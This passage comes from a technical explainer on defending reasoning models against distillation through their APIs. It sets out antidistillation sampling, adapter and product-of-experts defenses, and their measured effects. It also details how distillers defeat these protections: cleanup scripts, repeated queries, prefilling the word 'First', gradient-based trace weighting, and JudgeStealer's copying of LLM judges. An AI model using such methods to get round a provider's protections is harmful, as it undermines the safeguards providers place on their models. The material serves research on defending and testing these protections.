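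Each training step for the adapter works as follows:

1. A proxy student calculates how it would learn from the teacher's text, then takes a small temporary step in the opposite direction, which makes it slightly worse at imitating the teacher.
2. The adapter shifts the teacher's probabilities toward those of the worsened proxy. It considers only the proxy's 50 most likely tokens and pushes hardest where the proxy is least certain.
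3. Two other terms in the loss hold the probabilities close to the original teacher's and to the predictions of one of its middle layers, which tend to favor smooth, ordinary wording.

The goals in steps 2 and 3 often conflict. If $g_u$ is the gradient for keeping the text useful and $g_a$ the gradient for harming the student, the training uses $g_u + \lambda g_a$ with

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right)$$

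The fraction measures how much of $g_a$ is already contained in $g_u$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, as in the paper, a fraction of 0.7 gives $\lambda = 0$, because the useful direction already harms the student enough. A fraction of 0 gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and a fraction of −0.5 gives $\lambda = 1$. The combined step therefore always contains at least half of $g_a$. With teacher accuracy at about 66% in both cases, the student scored 34.2% with this rule and 42.0% without it.

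The next table shows averages over three runs on GSM8K. The student is Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 43.5% without distillation. A language model graded the fluency of the text from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the mathematics was right.

| Strength $\delta$ | Teacher | Student | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94 |
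| 0.80 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| 0.85 | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

The mildest setting doesn't reduce the teacher's accuracy, but it lowers the student's score by only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs. At 0.80, the teacher and the student each lose nearly 10 points. Raising the strength to 0.85 lowers the teacher's score by another 12, so the provider has to set it carefully. Antidistillation sampling, which makes its changes during text generation, left the student 3 to 4 points higher than the adapter did at similar teacher accuracies, except at the strongest setting, where the results varied too much to compare. It also took 89 seconds per batch of answers, compared with 32 for the adapter and 26 for the unprotected teacher.

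The protection was weaker on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The strongest setting lowered the teacher's score from 70.0% to 63.5% but the student's only from 51.2% to 47.0%, still far above the 25.6% it scored without distillation. The protection also depended on the choice of student. On GSM8K, the strongest setting lowered the teacher's score to 65.1%, but a Qwen2.5-3B student trained on the teacher's text scored 67.7%.

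A simple filter removed much of the remaining effect. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Dao and colleagues discarded the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity under the student's original model. In a single run, the Llama student's score rose from 34.2% to 44.6% at the strongest setting and from 47.3% to 51.8% at the next one. They did not test a distiller who paraphrases the traces or checks them for errors.

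Fluent text can also contain bad reasoning. The same paper calls a correct answer with spoiled reasoning *anti-distillation hacking*. Its team read traces for 50 GSM8K problems without knowing which defense had produced them. At a teacher accuracy of about 79%, 6 of the adapter's 42 correct answers had reasoning that was wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with the answer. For antidistillation sampling, 9 of 40 correct answers did, too small a difference to show that either defense is better. The evaluation may hide some of the damage because it inserts the words "Final Answer" and an opening answer box after the reasoning, so a model whose reasoning has broken down still gives an answer that can be scored.

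### When the answer is only a score

Some customers use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copied such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack asks the judge to score single answers, and it chooses questions on which the current copy's predictions are uncertain or which are likely to expose the judge's biases. It then converts the scores into comparisons and rankings without further queries. This works because comparisons derived from scores agree with the judge's direct comparisons about 89% of the time. At best, the copies matched 73% of the judges' scores, 87% of their comparisons and 72% of their rankings.

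Sun and colleagues report that the attack still worked when the provider perturbed the judge's outputs to defend against distillation. They also note that an API returning only text leaves little room to perturb answers without lowering their quality. A judge leaves even less room, because the customer pays for the score, and an error large enough to mislead a student would also mislead the customer.

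## How does antidistillation sampling work?

Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher model samples tokens without changing its parameters. At each position, it favors tokens that would worsen the performance of a student trained on them over tokens that would improve it. Savani and colleagues had two goals: training on the text should not make a student better at a chosen task, and the text should stay likely under the teacher's ordinary probabilities. All the calculations use a proxy student.

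### The harm from one token

Suppose the teacher is partway through a trace and $x$ is a candidate for the next token. Write $q_\theta(x)$ for the probability that the proxy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to $x$ after the text so far. A distiller who trains on $x$ shifts the student's parameters to make $x$ more likely. For the proxy, one such training step is

$$\theta^+ = \theta + \eta\,\nabla \log q_\theta(x)$$

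The gradient $\nabla \log q_\theta(x)$ gives how fast the log-probability of $x$ changes as each parameter increases, and $\eta$ is the step size.

The provider also needs a *task loss* $\ell(\theta)$, which measures how badly the proxy does at the task the provider wants to protect. Savani and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss on a set of reasoning traces for that task. The harm from training on $x$ is the change in the task loss:

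$$\Delta(x) = \ell(\theta^+) - \ell(\theta)$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, training on $x$ makes the proxy worse at the task, so the provider wants the teacher to pick $x$ more often. But calculating $\Delta$ directly would be far too slow. To choose a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the provider would have to run 100,000 separate training steps and measure the task loss on a whole dataset after each one.

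### Replacing 100,000 gradients with two runs of the proxy

The calculation gets easier if the training step is very small. Dividing $\Delta(x)$ by $\eta$ and letting $\eta$ shrink to zero gives the inner product of two gradients:

$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta} = \langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla \log q_\theta(x) \rangle$$

This is positive when a step toward $x$ also increases the task loss. Dividing by $\eta$ rescales every token's value by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the tokens compare. The provider can calculate the first gradient, $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$, once and store it, because it doesn't depend on the token or the text. But the second gradient differs for every token.

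An inner product has the same value in either order, however. The expression above is the rate at which the task loss changes when the parameters move toward $x$, but it is also the rate at which the log-probability of $x$ changes when the parameters move along $g$. The second reading needs only one direction for the whole vocabulary, and a single run of a language model, a *forward pass*, gives the probabilities of all tokens at once. So the provider keeps two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly along $g$ and one shifted slightly the other way, and compares their outputs:

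$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x) - \log q_{\theta-\epsilon g}(x)}{2\epsilon}$$

The copy at $\theta + \epsilon g$ is slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, and the copy at $\theta - \epsilon g$ is slightly better. A token gets a high value if the worse copy gives it more probability than the better copy does.

An invented proxy with two parameters and three tokens shows that the two calculations agree. Here $g = (2, -1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$:

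| Token | Gradient of its log-probability | Inner product with $g$ | Better copy | Worse copy | $\hat\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.5, 1) | −2 | 0.5100 | 0.4900 | −2.0 |
| B | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.2475 | 0.2525 | 1.0 |
| C | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.2426 | 0.2576 | 3.0 |

Computing the inner products requires a separate gradient for each token, while the last column requires only the two copies' probabilities. The algorithm printed in the paper instead compares the worse copy with the unshifted proxy. This also takes two passes but is a little less accurate, and would give −2.02, 0.98 and 2.98 here.

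The models store numbers in 16 bits, so a very small shift $\epsilon$ is lost to rounding, while a large one makes the approximation inaccurate. Savani and colleagues chose 0.01 and recommend checking the value on the specific model being used. They also tried calculating the inner product exactly, which made sampling about eight times slower and gave similar results.

### The sampling rule

Savani and colleagues call $\hat\Delta$ the *penalty term*, although a positive value makes a token more likely. The API samples each token from

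$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the teacher's probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, $\lambda$ is the strength of the defense, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty terms are −2, 1 and 3 as in the table, and the provider sets $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$. The rule then multiplies each probability by $e^{0.2\hat\Delta}$:

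- A: $0.6 \times e^{-0.4} = 0.402$
- B: $0.3 \times e^{0.2} = 0.366$
- C: $0.1 \times e^{0.6} = 0.182$

Dividing by the total, 0.951, gives about 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. The next table compares this with other settings:

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, $\tau = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$, $\tau = 1$ | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| $\lambda = 1$, $\tau = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
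| $\lambda = 0$, $\tau = 0.6$ | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.6$ | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the rule is ordinary sampling. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty counts for more, until the API returns the most harmful token whether or not it makes sense. The temperature divides only the teacher's term, so lowering it gives the teacher's preferences more weight relative to the penalty. Savani and colleagues used $\tau = 0.6$ and found that other values between 0 and 1 made little difference to the protection.

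Allouah and colleagues give a theoretical reason for multiplying the teacher's probabilities by an exponential. Among all changes that stay within a given KL divergence of the original probabilities, this form makes the text least valuable for training, however that value is measured. The result holds for whole answers, so applying it token by token is an approximation.

The value of $\lambda$ means little by itself, because the penalty terms scale with the length of $g$, which depends on the proxy and on how the provider computes the task loss. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, the teacher scored 82.0% on GSM8K at $\lambda = 0.00248$. Allouah and colleagues reached 82.1% with the same teacher and proxy at $\lambda = 0.052$, about 21 times as high. A provider therefore has to choose $\lambda$ by trying different values and measuring the teacher's accuracy at each.

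### How small changes add up

In the worked example, A is still the most likely token after the change. To see why the change matters anyway, take the average penalty term of the sampled token. Without the defense it is

$$0.6 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = -0.6$$

so a typical token at this position helps the student. With the defense, the average is about +0.11. As long as the training steps are small, the effects of the tokens on the task loss simply add up, so 100 positions like this one would contribute −60 without the defense and +11 with it. Text that would have taught the student something now makes it slightly worse.

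The teacher is more certain than this at most positions in a trace. If it gives A a probability of 0.99, B 0.008 and C 0.002, the same penalty terms leave A at 0.98. Libon and colleagues found that, on real traces, the defense changes the most likely token more often where the teacher is uncertain. That may be why the arithmetic in lightly poisoned traces is usually right. Few tokens are plausible after "2 times 30 is", but a new paragraph can begin in many ways.

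An odd token also affects the tokens after it, because the teacher continues from the text it has already written. Libon and colleagues describe traces in which the teacher repeated a meaningless string. Each repetition made another more likely, until the trace reached its maximum length.

The derivation covers only one small training step, but a real student takes thousands, so its parameters move away from where they started and $g$ becomes out of date. Savani and colleagues therefore tracked two losses while the student trained. The student's loss on the poisoned traces fell, so it was learning to imitate them, but its loss on the protected task rose.

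### Measured effects

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Savani and colleagues split each benchmark's training questions 70/30. The distiller collected the teacher's traces for the larger set. The teacher answered the smaller set with the defense off, and the proxy's loss on those answers served as the task loss.

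Allouah and colleagues later repeated the GSM8K and MATH experiments with the same three models. These are results for passive distillers:

| Benchmark | Tested by | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Savani and colleagues | 90% → 89% | 65% → 56% |
| GSM8K | Allouah and colleagues | 87.2% → 82.1% | 57% → 34% |
| MATH | Allouah and colleagues | 61.8% → 61.2% | 15.2% → 9.0% |

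In each case the student lost far more accuracy than the teacher. Savani and colleagues report that on MMLU, too, the student's accuracy fell while the teacher lost relatively little. High-temperature sampling hurts the student much less for the same loss in teacher accuracy. When Savani and colleagues raised the temperature until the teacher dropped from 90% to 89% on GSM8K, the student's accuracy did not fall at all. In one comparison from their conference slides, made at equal teacher accuracy, training on temperature-sampled traces improved the student by about 30 points, while training on poisoned traces made it about 6 points worse than no training.

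That last figure depends on the undistilled baseline. Llama-3.2-3B scores close to zero on GSM8K when given only the question, so Savani and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt when they measured the undistilled student. A distiller could do the same, so the comparison is fair, but the higher baseline also makes it easier for a student trained on defended outputs to score below it.

"Antidistillation Sampling" also tests whether the penalty terms contain real information or only add noise. The test, called *permutation sampling*, calculates the penalty terms as usual, then shuffles them among the tokens and flips their signs at random. This preserves the size of the disturbance but removes the information about which tokens are harmful. At the same teacher accuracy, the shuffled version hurt the student less, so the proxy's estimates matter.

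The benefit varies a lot by benchmark. According to the slides, when the teacher loses 5 points, the student loses about 20 on one benchmark, 10 on another, and only about 3 on the hardest, presumably MATH. Allouah and colleagues got a better result on MATH, where the student lost 6 points and the teacher lost almost none. But this student had learned little from the undefended traces, and its score varied noticeably between runs.

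### Transfer to an unknown student

To be useful, the defense must harm student models other than the proxy. In the main experiments, the harm carried over from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student. Results were broadly similar when Savani and colleagues used a teacher, proxy and student all from the Qwen family or all from the Llama family.

The teacher and the proxy need the same vocabulary because the rule adds their values token by token. The main experiments met this condition by using a teacher built on a Qwen model. A company with its own vocabulary would probably have to use one of its own smaller models as the proxy.

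The published code uses Qwen2.5-3B as the default proxy for every student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept this default for a Qwen2.5-0.5B student, which is one-sixth the proxy's size. A smaller proxy would reduce the compute needed to run the defense. However, the defense's calibration changed when Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3B proxy with a 1.5B one, so a provider that switches proxies will probably need to tune $\lambda$ again.

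### What poisoned traces look like

Savani and colleagues published sample traces for several strengths. At a teacher accuracy of 82%, a trace about a girl named Betty who is saving for a wallet is sound nearly to the end. It then repeats its conclusion twice, first about "Stingy Betty" and then about "beverage Stingy Betty". A customer would notice this but could still use the answer.

At 71% accuracy, a poisoned trace about a painter's sales opens by repeating the word "fiber". It then includes an apology that the teacher's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a format that programs use to call each other, before solving the problem correctly. The temperature-sampled trace for the same question, at about the same accuracy, reads more smoothly but swaps the numbers of large and small paintings and gets a wrong total before correcting it.

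At 28%, a poisoned trace about jaguars, snakes and beetles is largely unreadable, with long runs of repeated Chinese characters and English fragments, but it still ends with the right answer, 1,080. As in the adapter tests, the evaluation prompts for a final answer after the reasoning, so the teacher's answer can be marked correct even when few people could follow the explanation.

Libon and colleagues report that the stray tokens appear mostly at the start of a trace and between paragraphs. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, also found nonsensical tokens when they reproduced the method. Allouah and colleagues had a language model grade traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Antidistillation sampling produced fewer high-scoring traces than their own defense, which takes less compute and mixes the teacher's probabilities with the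 proxy's. Their defense stayed much closer to the undefended teacher. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with the model's grades.

### Choosing a task to protect

The provider has to decide in advance which ability to protect, because $g$ comes from the loss on a particular task. The choice was easy in these experiments because the questions for the task loss came from the same benchmark as the distiller's questions and the final test. The defense therefore targeted exactly the ability that the researchers measured.

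A real distiller may want to train a student in mathematics, programming and general knowledge at once. The provider could calculate the task loss on a large mixed dataset, and this wouldn't slow down the answers because the calculation is done only once. But a token that hurts the student's mathematics may help its programming, and the two effects partly cancel in a combined loss. Results on separate benchmarks don't show how much protection would remain.

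*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues) uses a task loss that measures the student's tendency to choose tokens from a secret list, instead of an ability. A student trained on the teacher's text then picks those tokens unusually often, which the provider can detect with a statistical test. This doesn't prevent copying, but it gives the provider evidence of it afterwards.

### Limits the developers acknowledge

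Savani and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and used no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Zico Kolter, who presented the work in a talk in April 2025, said it was "not a practical approach yet by any means". He did not expect anyone to accept the loss of teacher accuracy needed to make the traces useless to a student.

The two extra passes per token also make the method more expensive to run. With a proxy about half the size of the teacher, they roughly double the computation, even at the mildest setting. Ngo and Chattopadhyay add that the method is hard to combine with vLLM, widely used software for running language models efficiently, because the server has to run the teacher and the proxy copies together for every token.

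Kolter also expected that distillers could get around the defense by filtering the text or sampling again, and later tests with adaptive distillers confirmed this.

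## Does antidistillation sampling survive a distiller who adapts?

Two studies from 2026 tested antidistillation sampling against distillers who do more than train on the text as received, and most of the protection disappeared in both. The studies used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original experiments.

Libon and colleagues also kept the original 5,231 GSM8K questions and the original training settings. They focused on strengths that kept the teacher's accuracy at or above 70%, which they treat as the minimum for practical use. When the teacher's accuracy fell from about 90% to 70%, the accuracy of a passive distiller's student fell by about 40%, to below the undistilled baseline. High-temperature sampling barely reduced the student's accuracy over the same range.

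### Cleaning up the text

The simplest attack is to run a cleanup script over the collected traces, which requires no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense. The script shortens any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes any line that repeats the line before it, and keeps only one copy of a repeated phrase of up to six tokens. In one example, the teacher correctly works out that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog and then fills dozens of lines with "xD". The script removes those lines and leaves the solution.

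This step alone lifted the student above its undistilled baseline at every strength in the range. Libon and colleagues also tried other ways to clean the traces:

| Clean-up method | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini marks stray tokens for deletion, after the script has run | Student loses only about as much accuracy as the teacher |
| The student model rewrites each trace, guided by two examples | Similar at milder strengths, then levels off at about 40% accuracy |
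| Distiller discards traces with wrong answers | Marginal gain |
| Distiller inserts "hmm", "wait" and similar words, after the script | Little better than the script alone |
| Distiller deletes tokens that the student finds improbable, after the script | Worse than the script alone |

GPT-4o mini could only choose tokens to delete, so it could not add mathematics of its own. The last method probably fails because it also deletes useful words. In one trace about tennis balls, it removed the beginnings of several sentences along with the junk.

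Throwing out whole traces works less well than cleaning them. Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, which raised the student's score by 2.6 points. When Dao and colleagues dropped the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity, the student's score changed by between −1.4 and +2.7 points, depending on the strength of the defense. Many poisoned traces contain a sound solution surrounded by nonsense, so discarding the whole trace throws away the solution too.

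### Asking again

A distiller can also repeat a question when the answer is wrong. Libon and colleagues first tested this without raising the query budget, so every repeat meant leaving out another question. Allowing one, two or three repeats made little difference.

A rough calculation, assuming the teacher has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, suggests why. Asking each of the 5,231 questions once gives about 3,662 correct traces. If the distiller retries each failed question once, a question takes 1.3 calls on average, so the same 5,231 calls cover only about 4,024 questions. The teacher gets 91% of these right within two tries, which again gives about 3,662 correct traces. Retrying reduces the number of wrong traces but doesn't produce more correct ones, and removing wrong traces had hardly helped.

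Antidistillation sampling is less effective when the distiller can make more calls. Libon and colleagues raised the query budget to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the data budget, allowing up to two repeats per question before moving on, and the student's accuracy rose steadily. At the three mildest of the five strengths they tested, a query budget of twice the data budget brought the student's accuracy almost back to the level expected with temperature sampling.

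This attack needs a way to recognize wrong answers. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a distiller who collects solutions to new problems would need some other check, such as running code or comparing several attempts.

### How many tries should a test allow?

The outcome depends heavily on the query budget, so a fair test has to justify its choice of budget. Libon and colleagues base theirs on how much the defense harms customers. A customer who needs a correct answer from a degraded teacher has to ask more than once on average. A distiller using the same API has no reason to try fewer times, so a test should allow the distiller as many tries per prompt as the customer needs. They call this the *matched-utility budget*.

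If the teacher answers question $i$ correctly with probability $a_i$, the customer needs $1/a_i$ tries on average. The budget for all $D$ questions is therefore

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Suppose the defended teacher always solves half of the questions and solves the other half 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%, and it needs an average of $(1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75$ tries per question, which gives a budget of 9,154 calls for 5,231 questions. If every question had a 70% chance instead, the average would be only 1.43. A few very hard questions can therefore raise the budget a lot. Libon and colleagues counted only the questions that the teacher solved within 16 tries, which made up more than 90% of the questions in the practical range, so their budget estimates are too low.

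Making the defense stronger also raises the budget, which works against the provider. Libon and colleagues estimated, by interpolating between the budgets they had measured, that the student recovered almost completely with this budget at the stronger settings in the range. Under temperature sampling, the same rule made almost no difference to the student.

The rule works better as a standard for tests than as a forecast of what distillers will do. Many customers can't tell that an answer is wrong, so they never ask again, while a well-funded distiller may ask far more often than any customer. Libon and colleagues also suggest setting the standard by what the distiller could afford compared with its next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

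### One word from the caller

Libon and colleagues then repeated the budget experiments for an API that allows prefilling and made every answer begin with the word "First". This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points at every budget. With the larger budgets, the student's accuracy almost matched its accuracy under temperature sampling across the whole practical range.

A single word can have this effect because the defense changes the top token more often where the teacher is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is the *entropy*, $H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. It is 0.90 for three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but only 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002.

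Libon and colleagues found that entropy across whole traces was lower when the answer began with "First". With that opening, the defense changed the top token at fewer positions, and more traces reached the right answer. In one example, the defended teacher adds up a shopper's purchases wrongly and concludes her shoes cost $129. A new attempt beginning with "First" gives the correct price of $41, although a few stray names remain.

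A provider can close this route by not accepting prefilled answers. But the script and the repeated questions need only an ordinary text API.

### A game between provider and distiller

In Allouah and colleagues' approach, the distiller gives useful traces more weight in training, without making new calls or deleting any traces. They describe the conflict as a *minimax game*, in which the provider tries to minimize the distiller's maximum gain.

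Let $v(x,y)$ be the value to the student of training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The ordinary teacher produces answers with probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the provider releases answers with altered probabilities $\pi_{\text{rel}}$. By weighting the released traces, the distiller effectively trains on a third mix, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}}[v(x,y)]$$

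under two limits, both averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ protects customers by keeping the released answers close to the ordinary ones. The limit $\rho$ sets how selective the distiller can be. The KL divergence becomes infinite if $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ includes an answer that the provider would never release, so the distiller can only choose among released answers.

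The best response of each side has the same form, an *exponential tilt*:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

The distiller tilts toward valuable answers and the provider tilts away from them. The proof for the distiller is short. Write $\pi_\eta$ for the tilted mix and $Z$ for the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. For any other mix $\pi$ and any one prompt, the definition of the KL divergence gives

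$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}) = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)\Big)$$

The left side is the value of the mix minus a penalty for moving away from the released text. The right side is largest when $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$ is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ is the tilted mix $\pi_\eta$. The distiller then raises $\eta$ until the divergence from the released text reaches $\rho$. The provider's proof is the same with the sign of $v$ reversed.

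Putting one formula into the other shows why weighting is such a threat. If both sides measure value in the same way, the distiller ends up with

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$$

When $\eta = \lambda$, the two tilts cancel and the distiller recovers the ordinary teacher's mix of traces. In practice the cancellation is incomplete because the distiller has a limited number of traces and estimates their value with a different model.

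The provider's formula also assumes a passive distiller. A provider who expected the weighting would have to solve the full game. Allouah and colleagues prove that this game has a solution, but neither defense they tested uses it.

### Turning the defense's calculation around

To apply its formula, the distiller needs a number for the value of each trace. Antidistillation sampling estimates how much a token would harm a proxy student, and the distiller can calculate the same quantity for whole traces and flip its sign. At each training step, the distiller does the following:

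1. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the current student's loss on the target task, for example on a held-out validation set.
2. For each trace in a small batch, calculate $v = -\langle g,\ \nabla\log q(y \mid x)\rangle$, where $q$ is the student's probability for the trace. This is positive if training on the trace would improve the student at the task.
3. Weight each trace by $e^{\eta v}$, rescaled so that the weights in the batch add up to 1, and train on the weighted batch.

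For example, with $\eta = 0.5$, the setting in the experiments, three invented traces with values of 2, 0 and −2 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. The distiller also has an advantage over the provider because it recalculates its gradient from the real student throughout training, while the provider calculates its gradient only once, from a proxy. But the distiller needs some reliable data of its own to measure the loss on.

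### Mixing the teacher with a weaker model

The provider's formula works with any measure of value, and Allouah and colleagues used it to design a cheaper defense. They reasoned that a student has most to learn where the teacher is confident and the student is not, so they measured value as the gap between the two log-probabilities:

$$v = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ comes from the proxy student. Substituting this into the provider's tilt, with $\gamma$ for the strength, gives

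$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\gamma(\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}})} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\ \pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, called a *product of experts*. The provider releases the teacher's text at $\gamma = 0$ and the proxy's text at $\gamma = 1$. The formula applies to whole answers, but the defense approximates it one token at a time. The defense uses no gradients and runs the proxy once per token instead of twice.

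Here is an invented position in a trace, with $\gamma = 0.65$ and a temperature of 1:

| | Clever step | Ordinary step | Stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Proxy student | 0.100 | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| Product of experts | 0.244 | 0.755 | 0.001 |

The mixture suppresses the clever step, which the proxy would not have produced, and favors the ordinary one. The stray token stays rare because both models give it a low probability. Antidistillation sampling could make the same token common if its penalty term were large enough.

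### Results against weighting

Allouah and colleagues chose strengths at which the two defenses leave the teacher with similar accuracy. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Benchmark and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
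| GSM8K, product of experts | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.00× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

Weighting did not help students of the undefended teacher, so it seems to work by countering the defense rather than by improving training in general. On GSM8K, it recovered three quarters of the accuracy that the passive student had lost to antidistillation sampling, and more than half of the accuracy lost to product of experts. Under antidistillation sampling, the teacher and the adaptive student each lost about 5 points. Product of experts did slightly better, with the teacher losing 5.6 points and the adaptive student 7.2, but the 2-point difference in the adaptive student's loss is too small to rank the two defenses, given the variation between runs.

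On MATH, both defenses cost the teacher less than the adaptive student, though there were only a few points to protect.

Weighting also beat simple filtering. In a separate GSM8K experiment with newly generated traces, the adaptive student scored 51.0% against antidistillation sampling and 49.2% against product of experts. These scores were 15.7 and 12.7 points higher, respectively, than those of passive students trained on filtered traces.

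The recovery also occurs with a 1.5B proxy in place of the 3B one. With the smaller proxy, antidistillation sampling at its original strength lowered the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%. After Allouah and colleagues retuned it to bring the teacher back to 81.6%, the passive student scored 39.8% and the adaptive one 51.7%. Product of experts kept the teacher at 78.0% without retuning, but the adaptive student reached 52.9%.

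Even the damage to passive students is uncertain. Dao and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the same teacher and student models. It lowered the teacher's score to 84.0%, but the passive student still scored 55.7%, more than 20 points above the passive student in the table.

### Readability and speed

The clear advantage of product of experts is in the text that customers see. In the comparison described earlier, its traces got more high grades than those of antidistillation sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces on a five-point scale, with instructions to ignore length and style, and its grades differed from a human rater's by 0.4 points on average.

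In one example about empty airplane seats, the antidistillation trace restates the question and repeats the word "raid", while the product-of-experts trace solves the problem in four numbered steps. Product-of-experts traces are often much shorter than the teacher's ordinary ones because they leave out most of the hesitation and double-checking. Some also use a different method. Given $f(xy) = f(x)/y$ and $f(30) = 20$, the ordinary teacher works out a general formula for $f$ before calculating $f(40)$, while the product-of-experts trace substitutes $x = 30$ and $y = 4/3$ and gets 15 directly.

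Other measurements confirm that antidistillation sampling is slow. The batch times from Dao and colleagues given earlier amount to a 3.5-fold slowdown, and peak memory use rose from 20 to 39 gigabytes. The defended teacher's speed fell from 829 to 465 tokens per second, which accounts for about half of the slowdown. The rest came from longer answers, which had about twice as many tokens.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay found the same pattern with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher. The time to generate 20 GSM8K answers rose from 200 to 719 seconds, and the average answer grew from 247 to 512 tokens. In a larger set of defended answers, 10.4% contained repetition loops and 19.5% never gave a final answer. Their proxy was a Qwen model with a different vocabulary from Gemma's, and this mismatch may have made the text worse.

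### What remains untested

Both studies tested defenses only on teachers with at most 7 billion parameters, and only on grade-school and competition mathematics. Mathematics suits both attacks unusually well because a distiller can check the final answer and measure progress on similar problems. Weighting and repeated questions may work less well for tasks without clear answers, such as writing or open-ended research.

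Both defenses also belong to one family, since each uses a proxy student to adjust the teacher's token probabilities. Libon and colleagues did not test product of experts, so it is unknown how prefilling or a larger query budget would affect it. They also did not test multi-turn conversations or distillers with more prompts than queries.

Libon and colleagues combined the clean-up script with repeated questions and prefilling, but neither study combined these with weighting. A distiller could ask again until the answer is right, delete the repetitions and then weight what is left. The distiller could also continue training the student after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that simple attacks that look ineffective at first can succeed after the student goes through reinforcement learning.

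## Can reasoning be rewritten so that people can use it but students cannot?

Antidistillation sampling interferes with the teacher as it writes, so one bad token can spoil the rest of the trace and sometimes the answer. A provider can instead let the teacher finish and then edit the text. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives the provider much better control over how the text reads. The final answer can stay unchanged, the teacher needs no retraining, and the provider can edit more or less heavily without changing anything else.

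The approach relies on a difference between a person, who reads a trace to follow and check the argument, and a student, which has to learn to produce the same text from left to right, one token at a time. If some edits make imitation harder without making the argument harder to follow, a provider could show more than the summaries that many commercial APIs now return.

### Removing the self-talk

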